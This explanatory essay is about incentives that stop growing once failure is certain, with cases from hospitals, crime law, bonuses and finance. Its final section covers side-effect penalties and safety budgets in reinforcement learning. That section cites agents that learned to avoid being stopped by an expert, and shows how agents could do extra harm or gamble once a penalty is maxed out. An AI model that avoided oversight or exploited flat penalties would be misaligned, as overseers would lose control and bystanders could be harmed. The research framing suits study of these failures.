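Suppose a home has 100 residents. Twenty receive antipsychotics, and five of those have schizophrenia. The measure excludes those five, so the home's figure is 15 of 95, or 15.8%. If the home records schizophrenia for ten more of the residents on the drugs, the figure becomes 5 of 85, or 5.9%, though nobody's prescription has changed. After that, keeping those ten people sedated longer or at higher doses has no effect on the home's figure.

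The evidence here covers behaviour as well as incentives. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2021 that nearly a third of the residents whom nursing homes had recorded as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for the condition. A 2022 report found that these unsupported diagnoses had nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 and were concentrated in relatively few homes. A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because a doctor may have treated the resident without billing for schizophrenia. But the condition usually begins in early adulthood, so a cluster of new cases among people in their eighties is hard to explain medically.

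In January 2023 Medicare officials announced that they would audit nursing homes' schizophrenia records and lower the public star ratings of homes with a pattern of inaccurate coding. A false label could then hurt a home's rating more than an accurate antipsychotic figure would have. The inspector general's findings are good evidence that the labels were unreliable, and fairly good evidence that some homes were using them to improve their figures. The findings don't show whether residents received more drugs after being labeled than before, so we can't tell from them whether the exclusion led to further harm.

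In England, the hospital standardised mortality ratio divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number a statistical model predicts, and multiplies by 100. For many years the model gave patients with a palliative care code a higher predicted risk of death. Without some such allowance, a hospital that looked after many dying people would appear dangerous.

Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths, for a ratio of 100. The hospital then adds the palliative code to 20 patients' records, which raises each patient's predicted risk of death from 30% to 80%. Expected deaths rise to 110 and the ratio falls to 91, although the same people have died.

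The palliative care code protects a hospital less than the schizophrenia exclusion protects a nursing home. A palliative patient stays in the calculation, so if the patient dies, the number of actual deaths still goes up by one. The code raises the number of expected deaths, but the hospital keeps most of that benefit only if the patient survives. The hospital therefore has more incentive to apply the code too widely, especially to patients who will probably live, than to neglect patients who already have it.

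A rise in palliative coding can't by itself show that a hospital is gaming the ratio, because better recording of end-of-life care would produce the same rise. Reviewers could tell the two apart by checking case notes to see whether patients with the code had received palliative care. The NHS's summary mortality indicator, introduced in 2011, avoids the problem because it doesn't adjust for palliative care, but it can make a hospital with many dying patients look worse than it is.

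## Why would a rational agent do more harm after its failure is certain?

Suppose a water company saves £8,000 in maintenance for every sewage spill it allows. At the end of the year, the regulator either passes the company or fines it £100,000. The regulator's monitoring is imperfect, so each of the first ten spills makes the fine more likely, and after the tenth the fine is certain. The company cares only about money, and every spill does the same damage to the river.

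| Spills so far | Chance of the fine | What one more spill adds to the expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | £2,000 |
| 1 | 2% | £6,000 |
| 2 | 8% | £10,000 |
| 5 | 50% | £18,000 |
| 8 | 92% | £6,000 |
| 9 | 98% | £2,000 |
| 10 or more | 100% | £0 |

The company lets the first two spills happen, because allowing each one saves more than it adds to the expected fine. It prevents the third, which would add £10,000. But if bad luck has already caused eight spills, a ninth adds only £6,000, so the company stops maintaining its pipes. From the tenth spill onwards, further spills cost it nothing.

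In general, let $x$ be the amount of harm, $b$ the agent's gain from each unit of it, $K$ the penalty for a recorded failure, and $q(x)$ the probability of that failure. The agent chooses $x$ to maximise

$$bx - K\,q(x).$$

A little more harm raises the expected penalty at the rate $K q'(x)$, where $q'(x)$ is the slope of $q$. The agent stops where

$$K\,q'(x) = b.$$

In the example, $q(x) = 0.02x^2$ for up to five spills, so the slope is $0.04x$. Setting $100{,}000 \times 0.04x$ equal to 8,000 gives $x = 2$, which matches the table. Once $q$ reaches 1, its slope is zero, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid another spill.

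The slope is also close to zero when the agent is meeting the target by a wide margin, which is why the company tolerates its first two spills. The formula therefore predicts that agents will slack off when they are well above a target, give up when they are well below it, and try hardest in between. English hospital trusts cluster just above their 92% waiting-time target, which fits this pattern.

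The equation's second solution, eight spills, is the worst number for the company. Eight spills save £64,000 and bring an expected fine of £92,000, and the company would do better with either fewer spills or more.

The company may even do best by planning to fail. With two spills, it comes out £8,000 ahead on average. With 14, it saves £112,000 and pays a £100,000 fine, leaving it £12,000 ahead. If it could let that many happen, it would abandon maintenance in January. Doubling the fine would raise the number of spills needed to make this worthwhile from 14 to 26, but the eleventh spill would still cost the company nothing.

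### The same punishment for a small crime and a large one

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria applied this reasoning to crime in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), long before performance targets. He argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the greater crime when it brings them more advantage. The principle that a worse offence must carry a larger penalty, so that offenders have a reason to stop at the lesser one, is now called marginal deterrence.

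Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay that first appeared in 1970, used the principle to explain why societies don't punish everything as harshly as they can. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed the assault has nothing more to lose by killing. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Societies hold back even though harsher punishment can save money. Catching more offenders requires more police, whereas a bigger fine costs little extra to collect, and execution is cheaper than long imprisonment.

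The expected punishment for a crime is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a state can increase it for larger crimes by raising either one. Stigler observed that police pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, so a $5,000 theft may still be riskier than a smaller one even if the sentence is the same. Once a hospital's patient has passed a waiting limit, neither the penalty nor the chance of receiving it increases as the patient waits longer.

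Marginal deterrence reserves the harshest available penalty for the worst acts. Smaller offences must then carry lighter penalties, so some people will commit small offences that a harsher penalty would have prevented. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, modelled this trade-off for a regulator that monitors all acts at the same rate. They found that among less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor harmful acts should be legal.

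### California's third strike

In 1994 California adopted a "three strikes" law. A person with two earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years to life for any further felony, even a non-violent one. For many such people, adding violence to a theft would no longer lengthen the sentence much. For a person with only one such conviction, the law doubled the sentence for the next felony, so a worse crime still brought a longer sentence.

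Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. Iyengar estimates that the three-strikes law made people facing a third strike 28% less likely to reoffend, but that among those who did reoffend, the probability that the new crime was violent rose by about 9 percentage points. Robbery and rape became more common among the new crimes, and burglary and theft less common. Murder did not become more common. Iyengar attributes this to the death penalty, which still made the punishment for premeditated murder heavier than for the other crimes.

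The violent share could also have risen without anybody switching to a worse crime. Iyengar found that non-violent offenders accounted for about three quarters of the fall in crime. Suppose there were 100 offences before the law, half of them violent, and the law prevented 21 non-violent and seven violent ones. The violent share would rise from 50% to about 60%, even though the number of violent crimes fell from 50 to 43.

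There is also some evidence that burglars became more willing to use violence, since more rape and assault cases involved theft or burglary charges after the law. But Iyengar's totals imply that violent crime fell overall, with the law preventing about 74,000 violent crimes a year and adding 21,000.

The comparison behind all these estimates has a more serious problem. Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. Iyengar treated somebody who committed a burglary and then a theft as facing a third strike, and somebody who committed the theft first as facing only a second. But the statute counts only serious or violent felonies as earlier strikes. The theft doesn't count in either order, so both people had one strike and faced the same doubled sentence. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a flat penalty as intended.

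Marvell and Moody (2001) compared states over time in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* and found that the laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They suggest that a few criminals who fear the longer sentence kill victims and witnesses to avoid resistance and identification. In the formula, $q'(x)$ would then be negative because the worse crime lowers the chance of conviction, so the agent would gain from the extra harm even without saving any effort.

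The homicide estimates are surprisingly large, though. They show a similar rise in almost all of the 24 states with three-strikes laws, but Iyengar reports that states other than California rarely used theirs. A rarely used law might still frighten some offenders, but such a widespread rise makes other explanations more plausible, such as other changes in the states that passed these laws. The three-strikes studies are therefore weak evidence that people act on the logic of marginal deterrence, even though that logic is sound.

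### Paying the same for every sale

Employers face a similar problem when they pay for results. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Suppose the target is 20 sales and the month has three days left. A salesperson with only nine sales can't reach it, and one with 21 has already secured the bonus. Both gain by delaying their remaining customers until next month, because more sales this month won't change the bonus. If the employer instead pays a fixed commission on each sale, the next sale is worth the same after nine sales as after 21.

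A threshold can work well if the agent can't watch the results come in. Holmström discusses a model by the economist James Mirrlees in which a worker chooses an effort level once, and output equals that effort plus normally distributed luck. Extremely low output is then overwhelming evidence of low effort. An employer could pay everybody above a very low cutoff the same wage, punish anybody below it very severely, and do almost as well as if effort were visible. This depends on the worker learning nothing about the results before choosing, because a worker who can see the running total will adjust to it, as the salesperson does.

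Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, worked out the best contract for an agent who can adjust. In the version that Holmström describes in his lecture:

1. The agent either makes a sale or doesn't in each period, and effort raises the chance.
2. The agent sees the whole history of sales before choosing how hard to work next.
3. The employer sees the sales but not the effort, and pays at the end. The payment may depend on the order of the sales as well as their number.
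4. The agent has exponential utility, meaning that getting richer or poorer doesn't change how much the agent dislikes a given gamble. Effort costs the agent money, such as income forgone elsewhere.

The best contract is base pay plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever it occurs. Total pay is therefore linear in total sales, and the agent works equally hard throughout. Under the fourth assumption, a good or bad run changes how much the agent has earned but not how the agent views the next gamble, so the employer has no reason to change the reward along the way.

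Linear pay doesn't have to be strong. If the agent receives a share $\alpha$ of each extra pound of output, the best share in the simplest version is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''},$$

where $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the results, and $c''$ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If $r\sigma^2c''$ is 1, the agent should keep half of each extra pound, and if it is 3, a quarter. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be, because the agent would otherwise bear too much risk.

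Exact linearity depends on the assumptions. In a rough draft, *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, Hemmer (2017) gives the agent different preferences and finds that the best contract adds a convex part, so the reward per unit grows as results improve. In *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, Edmans and Gabaix (2009) obtain simple contracts without exponential utility by assuming that each period's luck comes before the agent acts, so the contract has to give the right incentive in every situation, not just on average. Under any of these assumptions, the salesperson has a reason to delay customers whenever pay is flat over some range and the salesperson can tell that the result will fall within it.

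A flat penalty is sometimes the right one. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, a householder can make a break-in less likely by locking the door but can't affect how much the burglars take. The best policy has a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest of the loss, because the insurer can't learn anything more about how careful the householder was from the size of the loss. The argument doesn't apply to a patient who has already waited too long in A&E, because staff can still shorten the rest of the wait.

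### Moving bad results into a lost year

An agent who has already failed in one period can also make that period's results worse so that the next period's look better. Suppose a manager's bonus is 5% of any profit above £10 million. The firm is on course for profits of £6 million this year and £14 million next year, which would earn the manager no bonus this year and £200,000 next year. If the manager records £3 million of next year's expenses early, the profits become £3 million and £17 million, and next year's bonus rises to £350,000. The firm makes £20 million over the two years either way, so a bonus of 5% of all profit would pay the manager £1 million in both cases.

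Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, looked for this in companies' accounts. Many bonus plans also had a maximum, which gave managers a similar reason to postpone profit in a very good year. He found that managers tended to make accounting choices that lowered reported profit when it was below the minimum for a bonus or above the maximum, and choices that raised it when it fell between the two. Holmström cites the study as evidence that such gaming is common.

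Later work supports only half of that result. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, also found managers holding back profit once they had reached the maximum bonus. But they found no sign of it below the minimum and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced that part of the pattern. The evidence on bonuses is therefore stronger for managers easing off after success than for managers piling up losses after failure. Moving an expense between years also misleads shareholders without necessarily making the firm poorer.

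Job-training agencies are a case closer to real harm. Under a US federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s, agencies could earn awards if enough of their trainees had jobs when they formally left, and the agencies had some choice over the leaving date. Suppose an agency needs 60% of its leavers to have jobs, and 45 of its first 100 do. If it records another 20 jobless trainees as leavers before the year ends, its rate falls from 45% to 37.5%. It misses the award either way, but those 20 can no longer lower next year's rate.

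In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found that agencies timed these exits to improve their awards, and that this gaming did some harm to the training. This supports the theory more directly than the bonus studies do, because the agencies chose when to record failures and their choice affected the people they served.

### An investor who may lose any amount, but not often

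Banks often limit risk with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. A cap on this figure controls how often large losses happen but not how large they are. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro asked what a rational investor would do under such a cap.

An example with three possible kinds of year is enough to show the effect. An investor has £100 and can buy claims that each pay £1 in one kind of year. The investor values equal percentage gains equally, so they spend on each kind of year in proportion to its probability.

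| Year | Probability | Price of a £1 claim | Wealth with no limit | With a probability limit | With an expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 50p | £140 | £133 | £133 |
| Middling | 20% | 25p | £80 | £96 | £89.33 |
| Bad | 10% | 25p | £40 | £38 | £44.67 |

With no limit, the investor spends £70 on the good year, £20 on the middling year and £10 on the bad one.

Now suppose the investor may end up with less than £96 no more than 10% of the time. Raising the middling year's payout from £80 to £96 costs £4, while raising the bad year's to £96 would cost £14. The investor therefore insures the middling year and leaves the bad one, which has a 10% chance of happening. To find the £4, the investor spends 5% less on the other two years, so the limit reduces wealth in the bad year from £40 to £38.

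The alternative is to limit the expected loss, measured by what it would cost today to insure every shortfall below £96. Under the probability limit, the only shortfall is £58 in the bad year, which would cost £14.50 to insure. If the new limit is also £14.50, the investor moves £6.67 from the middling year to the bad one, at no extra cost because claims on the two years have the same price. The investor gains from this because, although the bad year is half as likely, an extra pound is worth more than twice as much to somebody with £38 as to somebody with £96.

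The investor would have preferred this split, but the probability limit ruled it out because it falls short of £96 in 30% of years instead of 10%. Meeting the limit meant accepting a larger loss in the worst year, which the limit allowed because it didn't count the size of the loss.

Basak and Shapiro prove the general result for an investor who can trade continuously until a fixed date, under a limit on the probability of a large loss. The investor insures against the moderately bad states but not the worst ones, because those are the most expensive to insure. Whatever the investor's preferences, the total probability of the uninsured states is exactly what the limit permits. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, expected extreme losses are at least as large as they would be with no limit. If the limit is on expected losses instead, the investor partly insures against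 the worst states.

In their calculations, losses in the worst states were often two to ten times as large under the probability limit as under the expected-loss limit, but they were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. The probability limit makes losses in the worst states slightly larger, but its main fault is that it provides no protection against them.

The investor also takes the most risk before failure is certain. When the portfolio is close to the boundary between a moderately bad outcome and a very bad one, the investor holds more shares than an investor without a limit would, hoping to recover. Once a very bad outcome is almost certain, the investor moves back towards an ordinary portfolio. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that the possibility of sudden market jumps reduces the problem because it encourages the investor to insure against losses in every market state.

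### When the agent minds doing harm

The investor goes back to an ordinary portfolio because the remaining money still matters, even though the limit no longer does. Professionals may likewise care about harm that their score doesn't count. Iyengar's model of crime allows for this with a private "psychic" cost that differs from person to person, so only some offenders respond when penalties change.

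In the water company, let $m$ be the amount that a manager would give up to prevent one spill. The gain from each spill falls from $b$ to $b - m$, and the manager stops where

$$K\,q'(x) = b - m.$$

If $m$ is £5,000, the manager allows one spill instead of two while the fine is still in doubt. But after ten spills, each further spill still gains the manager £3,000, so the manager lets them continue. If $m$ is £9,000, more than the £8,000 saving, the manager prevents every spill, including the eleventh. A mild dislike of doing harm therefore helps while the penalty is still rising, but once failure is certain, only a dislike that outweighs the whole gain will prevent further harm.

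There is good evidence that this motive can be strong. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania after the state published report cards on their results. The surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as they did to the effect on profits. Some English hospitals also treated patients who had waited too long, even though doing so lowered the hospitals' scores. But Kolstad's surgeons were reacting to published death rates, so the study is less reassuring about harms that nobody reports to the people causing them.

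A penalty can also weaken the motive to avoid harm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres, some of which introduced a fixed fine for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. The researchers recorded how many parents were late but not how late they were, so the study can't show whether parents who were already late also took longer to arrive.

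People do some work without being paid for results. Holmström concludes from this that if an employer can measure quantity but not quality, and the two compete for the same hours, it may be best to pay no bonus. Any reward for quantity would draw effort away from quality, which the worker might have provided without a bonus.

This makes outright neglect unlikely in hospitals. Leaving a patient in a corridor beside an empty bed saves very little effort, and most nurses would give up far more than that to prevent it. The formula's prediction is stronger when two patients need the same bed. Making the late patient wait can then allow the other to be counted as on time, and a nurse can put the other patient first without feeling that anybody has been abandoned. A large enough penalty can also overcome a professional's scruples, as the threat of closure seems to have done in Newark's transplant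 programme. Among people who care about their work, the formula therefore predicts who gets scarce time and beds better than it predicts whether staff stop trying.

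## When do penalties on a reinforcement-learning agent stop growing with the damage?

A reinforcement-learning agent can damage things that its task reward doesn't cover, so designers often add a penalty for damage. In several common designs, this penalty stops growing after the first accident.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to carry a box across a room without breaking vases, even if nobody had listed vases among the things to avoid. At every step they subtract a penalty from the task reward $r$:

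$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The baseline $s'$ is the state used for comparison, such as the agent's starting state. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the world and the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight on that distance. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

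### One vase or a hundred

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Let

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and a $\gamma_r$ below 1 makes slow returns count for less. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, $R$ is the best available chance of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is then

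$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

Once the agent breaks a vase, which it can't mend, it can't return to the starting state, so the measure reaches its maximum of 1. It is still 1 after the agent breaks a hundred vases. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity, meaning that the penalty is the same for small and large damage.

Their alternative, relative reachability, adds up the loss of access to every state $s$ in the set of possible states $S$:

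$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Another measure, attainable utility, uses a set of goals instead of states. It averages how much the agent's best possible score on each goal has changed.

The researchers compared the three measures in small grid worlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move subtracts one point. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but the agent would then be on the other side of the box. Since the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, the unreachability penalty is at its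 maximum for both.

Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, averaged over 20 random seeds, on a scale where the safe path scores 1 and the corner scores 0. An agent with no penalty also scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. The researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each penalty, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failure. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty for both pushes, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one.

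The Box world contains only one box, so it can't show how a penalty grows as damage increases, but we can calculate this for a larger example. Suppose a room has 100 vases, the agent can break any of them, and a state is a list of which ones are broken. Each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the relative reachability penalty after $k$ breakages is $1 - 2^{-k}$. For attainable utility, suppose the designer includes one goal per vase, worth 1 while that vase is intact and 0 once it is broken.

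| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, breaking the first vase adds half a point to the penalty, and breaking the tenth adds about a thousandth of a point. The penalty grows with the damage, but most of the hundred vases add almost nothing to it. Attainable utility adds the same penalty for every vase here, but only because the designer gave each vase its own goal. If none of the goals depended on vases, breaking all of them would add no penalty.

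### When the second vase is free

The baseline also affects the penalty for breaking a second vase. Suppose the designer uses unreachability and always compares the room with its starting state. Once the agent has broken one vase, it receives the maximum penalty at every later step, so breaking another doesn't increase the penalty.

Breaking the second vase may even save the agent points. If $\beta$ is 10, the episode ends at the goal, and walking through the vase saves three steps, the agent avoids 30 points of penalty.

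The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. After the agent breaks a vase, the new baseline already contains the broken vase, so the penalty drops back to zero. If the agent then breaks a second vase, it can't return to the new baseline and receives another penalty. But if it pulls a tablecloth and breaks a hundred vases in one action, it receives only one penalty, a hundredth of the total it would receive for breaking them one at a time.

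A fixed baseline can also become unreachable when the agent has done nothing wrong. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off to stop the person eating it, and scored 0. The unreachability agent left the dish alone, as desired, but it did so because the moving belt had already made the starting state unreachable. Its penalty was stuck at 1, which had the same effect as no penalty. If there had been a vase in the restaurant, the penalty would have given the agent no reason to avoid breaking it.

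The stepwise baseline has a different gap. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch delayed effects like this, the penalty includes what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, so the agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent is no worse off if it leaves the door open. With attainable utility in its usual form, which penalises changes in either direction, the agent would be penalised again for saving the vase.

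If a penalty compares the agent's effects with what would have happened had it done nothing, and doing nothing would have led to a disaster, the agent can cause smaller harms without being penalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Exact relative reachability takes too much computation for anything much larger than these grid worlds. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning, instead assigns costs to particular events. Some costs grow with the size of the breach, but others are the same for any breach. A robot that slightly exceeds its speed limit gets the same cost at that step as one going twice as fast. The cost recurs at every step over the limit, so the total depends on how long the robot speeds but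 not on how far it exceeds the limit.

### Losses larger than the agent's budget

Clipping a reward means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that this can happen without the designer intending it. They study agents that must stop when a budget runs out. If such an agent has 10 points left and loses 100, only the first 10 affect its total.

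In one example, the budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves when the budget reaches zero. The assistant has one round left and a budget of 10.

| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
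| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer without clipping, but clipping makes it choose the answer that could do the most harm. The result is the same for any budget below 50. Changing the worst result from −100 to −1,000 wouldn't alter the choice, although the person who deployed the assistant might bear the whole loss.

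If many rounds remain, the assistant has a reason to be careful, because losing the user also means losing all the reward it could have earned later. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that agents with small budgets tend to play safe when they have a long time ahead and to gamble near the end. These results describe an ideal planner that knows all the probabilities, and a trained agent may not find the same strategy. An agent that finds it will gamble most when it has the least to lose, as marginal deterrence predicts for offenders.

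### Episodes that end at the first failure

Many simulations stop as soon as the agent breaks a rule. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) defends this practice by arguing that an ideal policy never breaks the rules, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do after breaking one. Ending bad runs early also speeds up training.

When an accident ends the episode, the agent's punishment is the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps, so it depends on when the accident happens and not on how much damage it does. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per step for 100 steps. If it scrapes a car at step 40, it loses the remaining 60 points, and it loses the same 60 if it hits a pedestrian instead. At step 99, it loses one point for either accident.

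Ending the episode early can also increase an agent's total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), a terminated agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. Zero can be better than continuing for a robot that loses a point per step to encourage speed. If the robot needs 20 steps to reach a goal worth 10 points, it finishes with −10, whereas crashing on the first step leaves it with −1.

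When future rewards are positive, termination strongly discourages the first failure. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which an expert can stop the agent. Even with the added training reward set to zero everywhere, agents learned to avoid being stopped, and their success at the task collapsed. The researchers therefore used truncation, which ends the training episode but still includes the next state in the agent's estimate of future reward, as if the episode had continued.

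A robot on a real street can keep driving after it scrapes a car. If a simulation ends at the first collision, its logs look the same whether the robot would have stopped or driven on into a row of parked cars. The designer learns how often the robot has a first accident but not how much damage would follow.

If the simulation ends at the first collision, the robot learns nothing about what to do after one. It might keep avoiding cars because it learned to avoid them in every other situation. If the simulation continues but penalizes only the first collision, the robot can learn to stop avoiding cars only if it can detect that it has already hit one, since otherwise it has to treat every collision as if it would be the first.

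*CaT* (2024), which presents a method for training legged robots, argues that an agent can't learn to recover from a violation if the episode always ends there. But training without resets is hard. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested agents on simulated object-handling tasks and increased how much of each task was irreversible. Performance collapsed as the agents got permanently stuck, and a comparison with reversible versions of the same shape confirmed that irreversibility was the cause. The agents failed to learn, which shows how much ordinary training relies on resets but isn't evidence that they would do extra harm.

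### Spent safety budgets

A safety budget allows the agent a limited total amount of harm per episode. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues let the agent observe how much of its budget remains, so that it can become more careful as the budget runs low. In theory the cost becomes infinite once the agent overspends. Since an infinite cost is awkward to train with, they replace it with a constant $n$:

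$$\tilde{c}_n(s_t, z_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} c(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary task cost, which the agent tries to minimise, and $z_t$ is the remaining budget.

Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm and the penalty $n$ is 100 for each step after the budget is exceeded. A robot has already caused 12 units and has 20 steps left. Ignoring discounting, its remaining penalties will total 2,000 whether it causes no more harm or another 50 units. It can't get back within the budget, because no action has a negative safety cost. If it can end the episode sooner by reaching its goal, each step it saves avoids a penalty of 100, which gives it an incentive to take a harmful shortcut.

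The method is meant to keep the agent from ever exceeding its budget, and a large $n$ may do that well. The fixed penalty matters if bad luck or an unfamiliar environment uses up the budget anyway. Because the agent observes its remaining budget, it can also tell when further harm no longer increases the penalty.

The more traditional Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the agent's reward for each unit of harm. If $\lambda$ is 3, the thirteenth unit reduces the reward by 3, just as the first did. But the method usually limits only the average harm across episodes, so an agent can meet the limit despite a few terrible episodes if many others are safe.

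*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both how often agents exceed their budgets and by how much. In one comparison, a method called A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD, at a rate of 0.158 against 0.123. But A-Lag's violations averaged about 13 units over budget and Safe AD's about 20, so A-Lag went over budget by less overall, even though Safe AD would look safer if only the number of violations were counted.

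### What an optimal controller does after failing

A trained agent may behave badly because it hasn't learned well. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) rule out this explanation in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* by calculating the best policy with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step.

In one example, a simulated vehicle has to keep its running costs low while having a 90% chance of staying out of a restricted area for the whole run. The controller keeps a yes-or-no record of whether the vehicle has entered. After the first entry, it minimises only the running cost and keeps driving through the area. An older method penalises every step spent inside, and its controller leaves as quickly as it can. Both met the 90% requirement, but the controller that ignored the area after the first entry had a lower average cost, 7,260 against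 7,580. Ignoring further violations was therefore optimal for the problem as the designers had stated it.

A per-step penalty doesn't fully solve this because, like a transplant programme's one-year survival count, it covers only harm that happens before the observation window closes. In another example, a fishery tries to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while maintaining a 75% chance of keeping at least 13 units of fish throughout. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. The controller with a one-time penalty fishes out whatever remains when the stock is at high risk. The controller with a per-step penalty limits its catch until near the end, then deliberately crashes the stock, because few steps remain in which the penalty can apply. The first controller caught 130.13 units and the second 121.69.

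In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), Schmid, Miller and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with 60% probability while using little energy. The standard controller often saved energy by staying near the start and not attempting the delivery from the outset. In the simplest environment, average energy use was 0.96 in its failed runs and 16.38 in its successful ones.

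The researchers changed the objective to count only the cost of successful runs. Failed runs then had a cost of 6.85, because the robot was now failing in real attempts. In an environment with a short but risky gap between obstacles, the average cost of a successful run fell from 16.23 to 14.31.

This removes the reward for giving up, but what the robot does after a failure still doesn't count. Ignoring it is reasonable in the researchers' example of a crashed quadcopter, whose battery use no longer matters, but not for a delivery robot that has hit one car and can still hit others.

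### Charging for what happens next

Several newer methods let the agent continue after a violation and still give it a reason to limit the damage.

*CaT* makes the probability of losing all future reward proportional to the size of the violation. After a small violation the agent can usually continue, so it has a chance to learn to recover. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to catching and steadying a tumbling object. The designer sets a maximum probability for each constraint, so the penalty can still stop growing once a violation is large enough. If the maximum is 50% and training has set the scale so that a violation of size 10 reaches it, a violation of size 5 has a 25% chance of ending all future reward, while violations of size 10 and size 40 both have a 50% chance.

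In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator keeps running after a violation, and all later reward is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the size of the violation. With $\lambda = 1$, a violation of size 1 leaves 37% of the later reward and one of size 2 leaves 14%. Because all later reward shrinks by the same factor, the agent faces the same trade-off between reward and further violations as before. A second violation carries almost no penalty only if the agent has little reward left.

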